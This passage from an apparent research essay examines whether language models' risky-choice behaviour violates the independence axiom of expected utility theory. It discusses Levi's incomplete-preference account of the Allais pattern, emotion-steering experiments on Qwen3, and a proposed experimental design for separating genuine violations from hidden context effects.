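Finally, the money in these tests is hypothetical. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 to choose between $20 and $30, it answered "Indifferent" after writing out an argument that an AI can't receive money. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. These utilities predicted 94 percent of new choices on average, but the study reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. Consistent answers to hypothetical questions may therefore be poor predictors of what a model will do.

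### Levi's reading

Helzner notes that the Allais choices need not violate independence. In 1986 the philosopher Isaac Levi explained them as a failure of completeness. In Levi's theory, an agent can leave its probabilities and utilities partly unsettled, so it may find two options acceptable without preferring either or being indifferent between them.

Suppose an agent hasn't settled whether to value 3,000 as the cautious system or the bold system did in the hidden-context example. The cautious system's utility function favours the safer option in both common-ratio pairs, while the bold system's favours the riskier option in both. Either option in each pair is therefore acceptable, and the agent may take the sure 3,000 in the first pair and the 20 percent chance of 4,000 in the second. Neither choice expresses a preference, because the agent prefers one lottery to another only when both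 utility functions do. Those preferences satisfy independence.

This makes the choices permissible but doesn't explain why the Allais pattern is often more common than its reverse. A further rule, to avoid the worst result when choosing between acceptable options, could explain it. An agent following this rule would take the sure 3,000. In the second pair both options can pay nothing, so the rule no longer favours the safer one.

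A small bonus can help distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,001 over the car whichever is listed first. If it can't compare them, the extra dollar needn't change its choices. Mazeika and colleagues raised the sum to $10,000, which is too large a change to distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences.

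### Separating a violation from a hidden context

Tak and colleagues induced emotions in Qwen3, either through the prompt or by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. The model almost never gambled when the prompt told it to act afraid, but when told to act angry, it sometimes gambled even though the sure sum was larger than the gamble's average payoff. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. An observer who recorded the lotteries but not the induced emotion would see large changes in the model's attitude to risk without knowing the cause.

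An experiment to separate a real violation from a hidden context would need four parts, some of which researchers have already tried:

| Part | Purpose | Work so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh lotteries | Avoid memorised answers | Ge and colleagues altered classic problems |
| Randomised contexts | Stop the options from determining the context | Mazeika and colleagues varied languages, labels and surrounding text; Tak and colleagues varied emotions |
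| Paired valuations | Check the choices with another kind of answer | Tak and colleagues estimated equivalent sure sums, which is half of the comparison |
| Outcomes with background facts | Allow for regret and other effects of the situation | Koch and colleagues supply the theory |

The lotteries should have unfamiliar amounts and closely matched options, such as a sure 3,170 against an 80 percent chance of 4,090. The prompt shouldn't tell the model to maximize money. Some prizes should have no obvious cash value, so that the model can't just calculate an average. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses invented prizes called Tenits and Tanas. It offers a choice between 10 Tenits for sure and an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, then repeats the choice with 10 Tanas as the sure prize. An agent that strictly prefers the sure prize both times violates betweenness, and therefore independence.

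The tester would then assign the context at random, independently of the lotteries. This context could include the earlier conversation, the system prompt, and the order and labels of the options. If the Allais pattern persists in every context, either the model violates independence or the tester has missed the relevant variable. In open models, the tester could also use added vectors, as Tak and colleagues did, to hold an internal state steady while the model reads the options.

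To collect valuations, the tester could ask the model what sum would make the two options equally attractive in each half of the common-ratio problem, as McGranaghan and colleagues did with people. Random errors can distort the average answers, so the tester should also collect choices.

The descriptions should also state whether a single draw determines the outcomes of both options, what the rejected option would have paid, and how much money the recipient already has. The tester could then check for regret by comparing choices when the options share a draw with choices when they have separate draws.

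Nobody appears to have combined all four parts. A simpler first step would be to add the missing second choice to the problems that Ge and colleagues used. They asked models to choose between a sure $3,500 and an 80 percent chance of $5,000. Also asking the models to choose between a 25 percent chance of $3,500 and a 20 percent chance of $5,000 would test independence.
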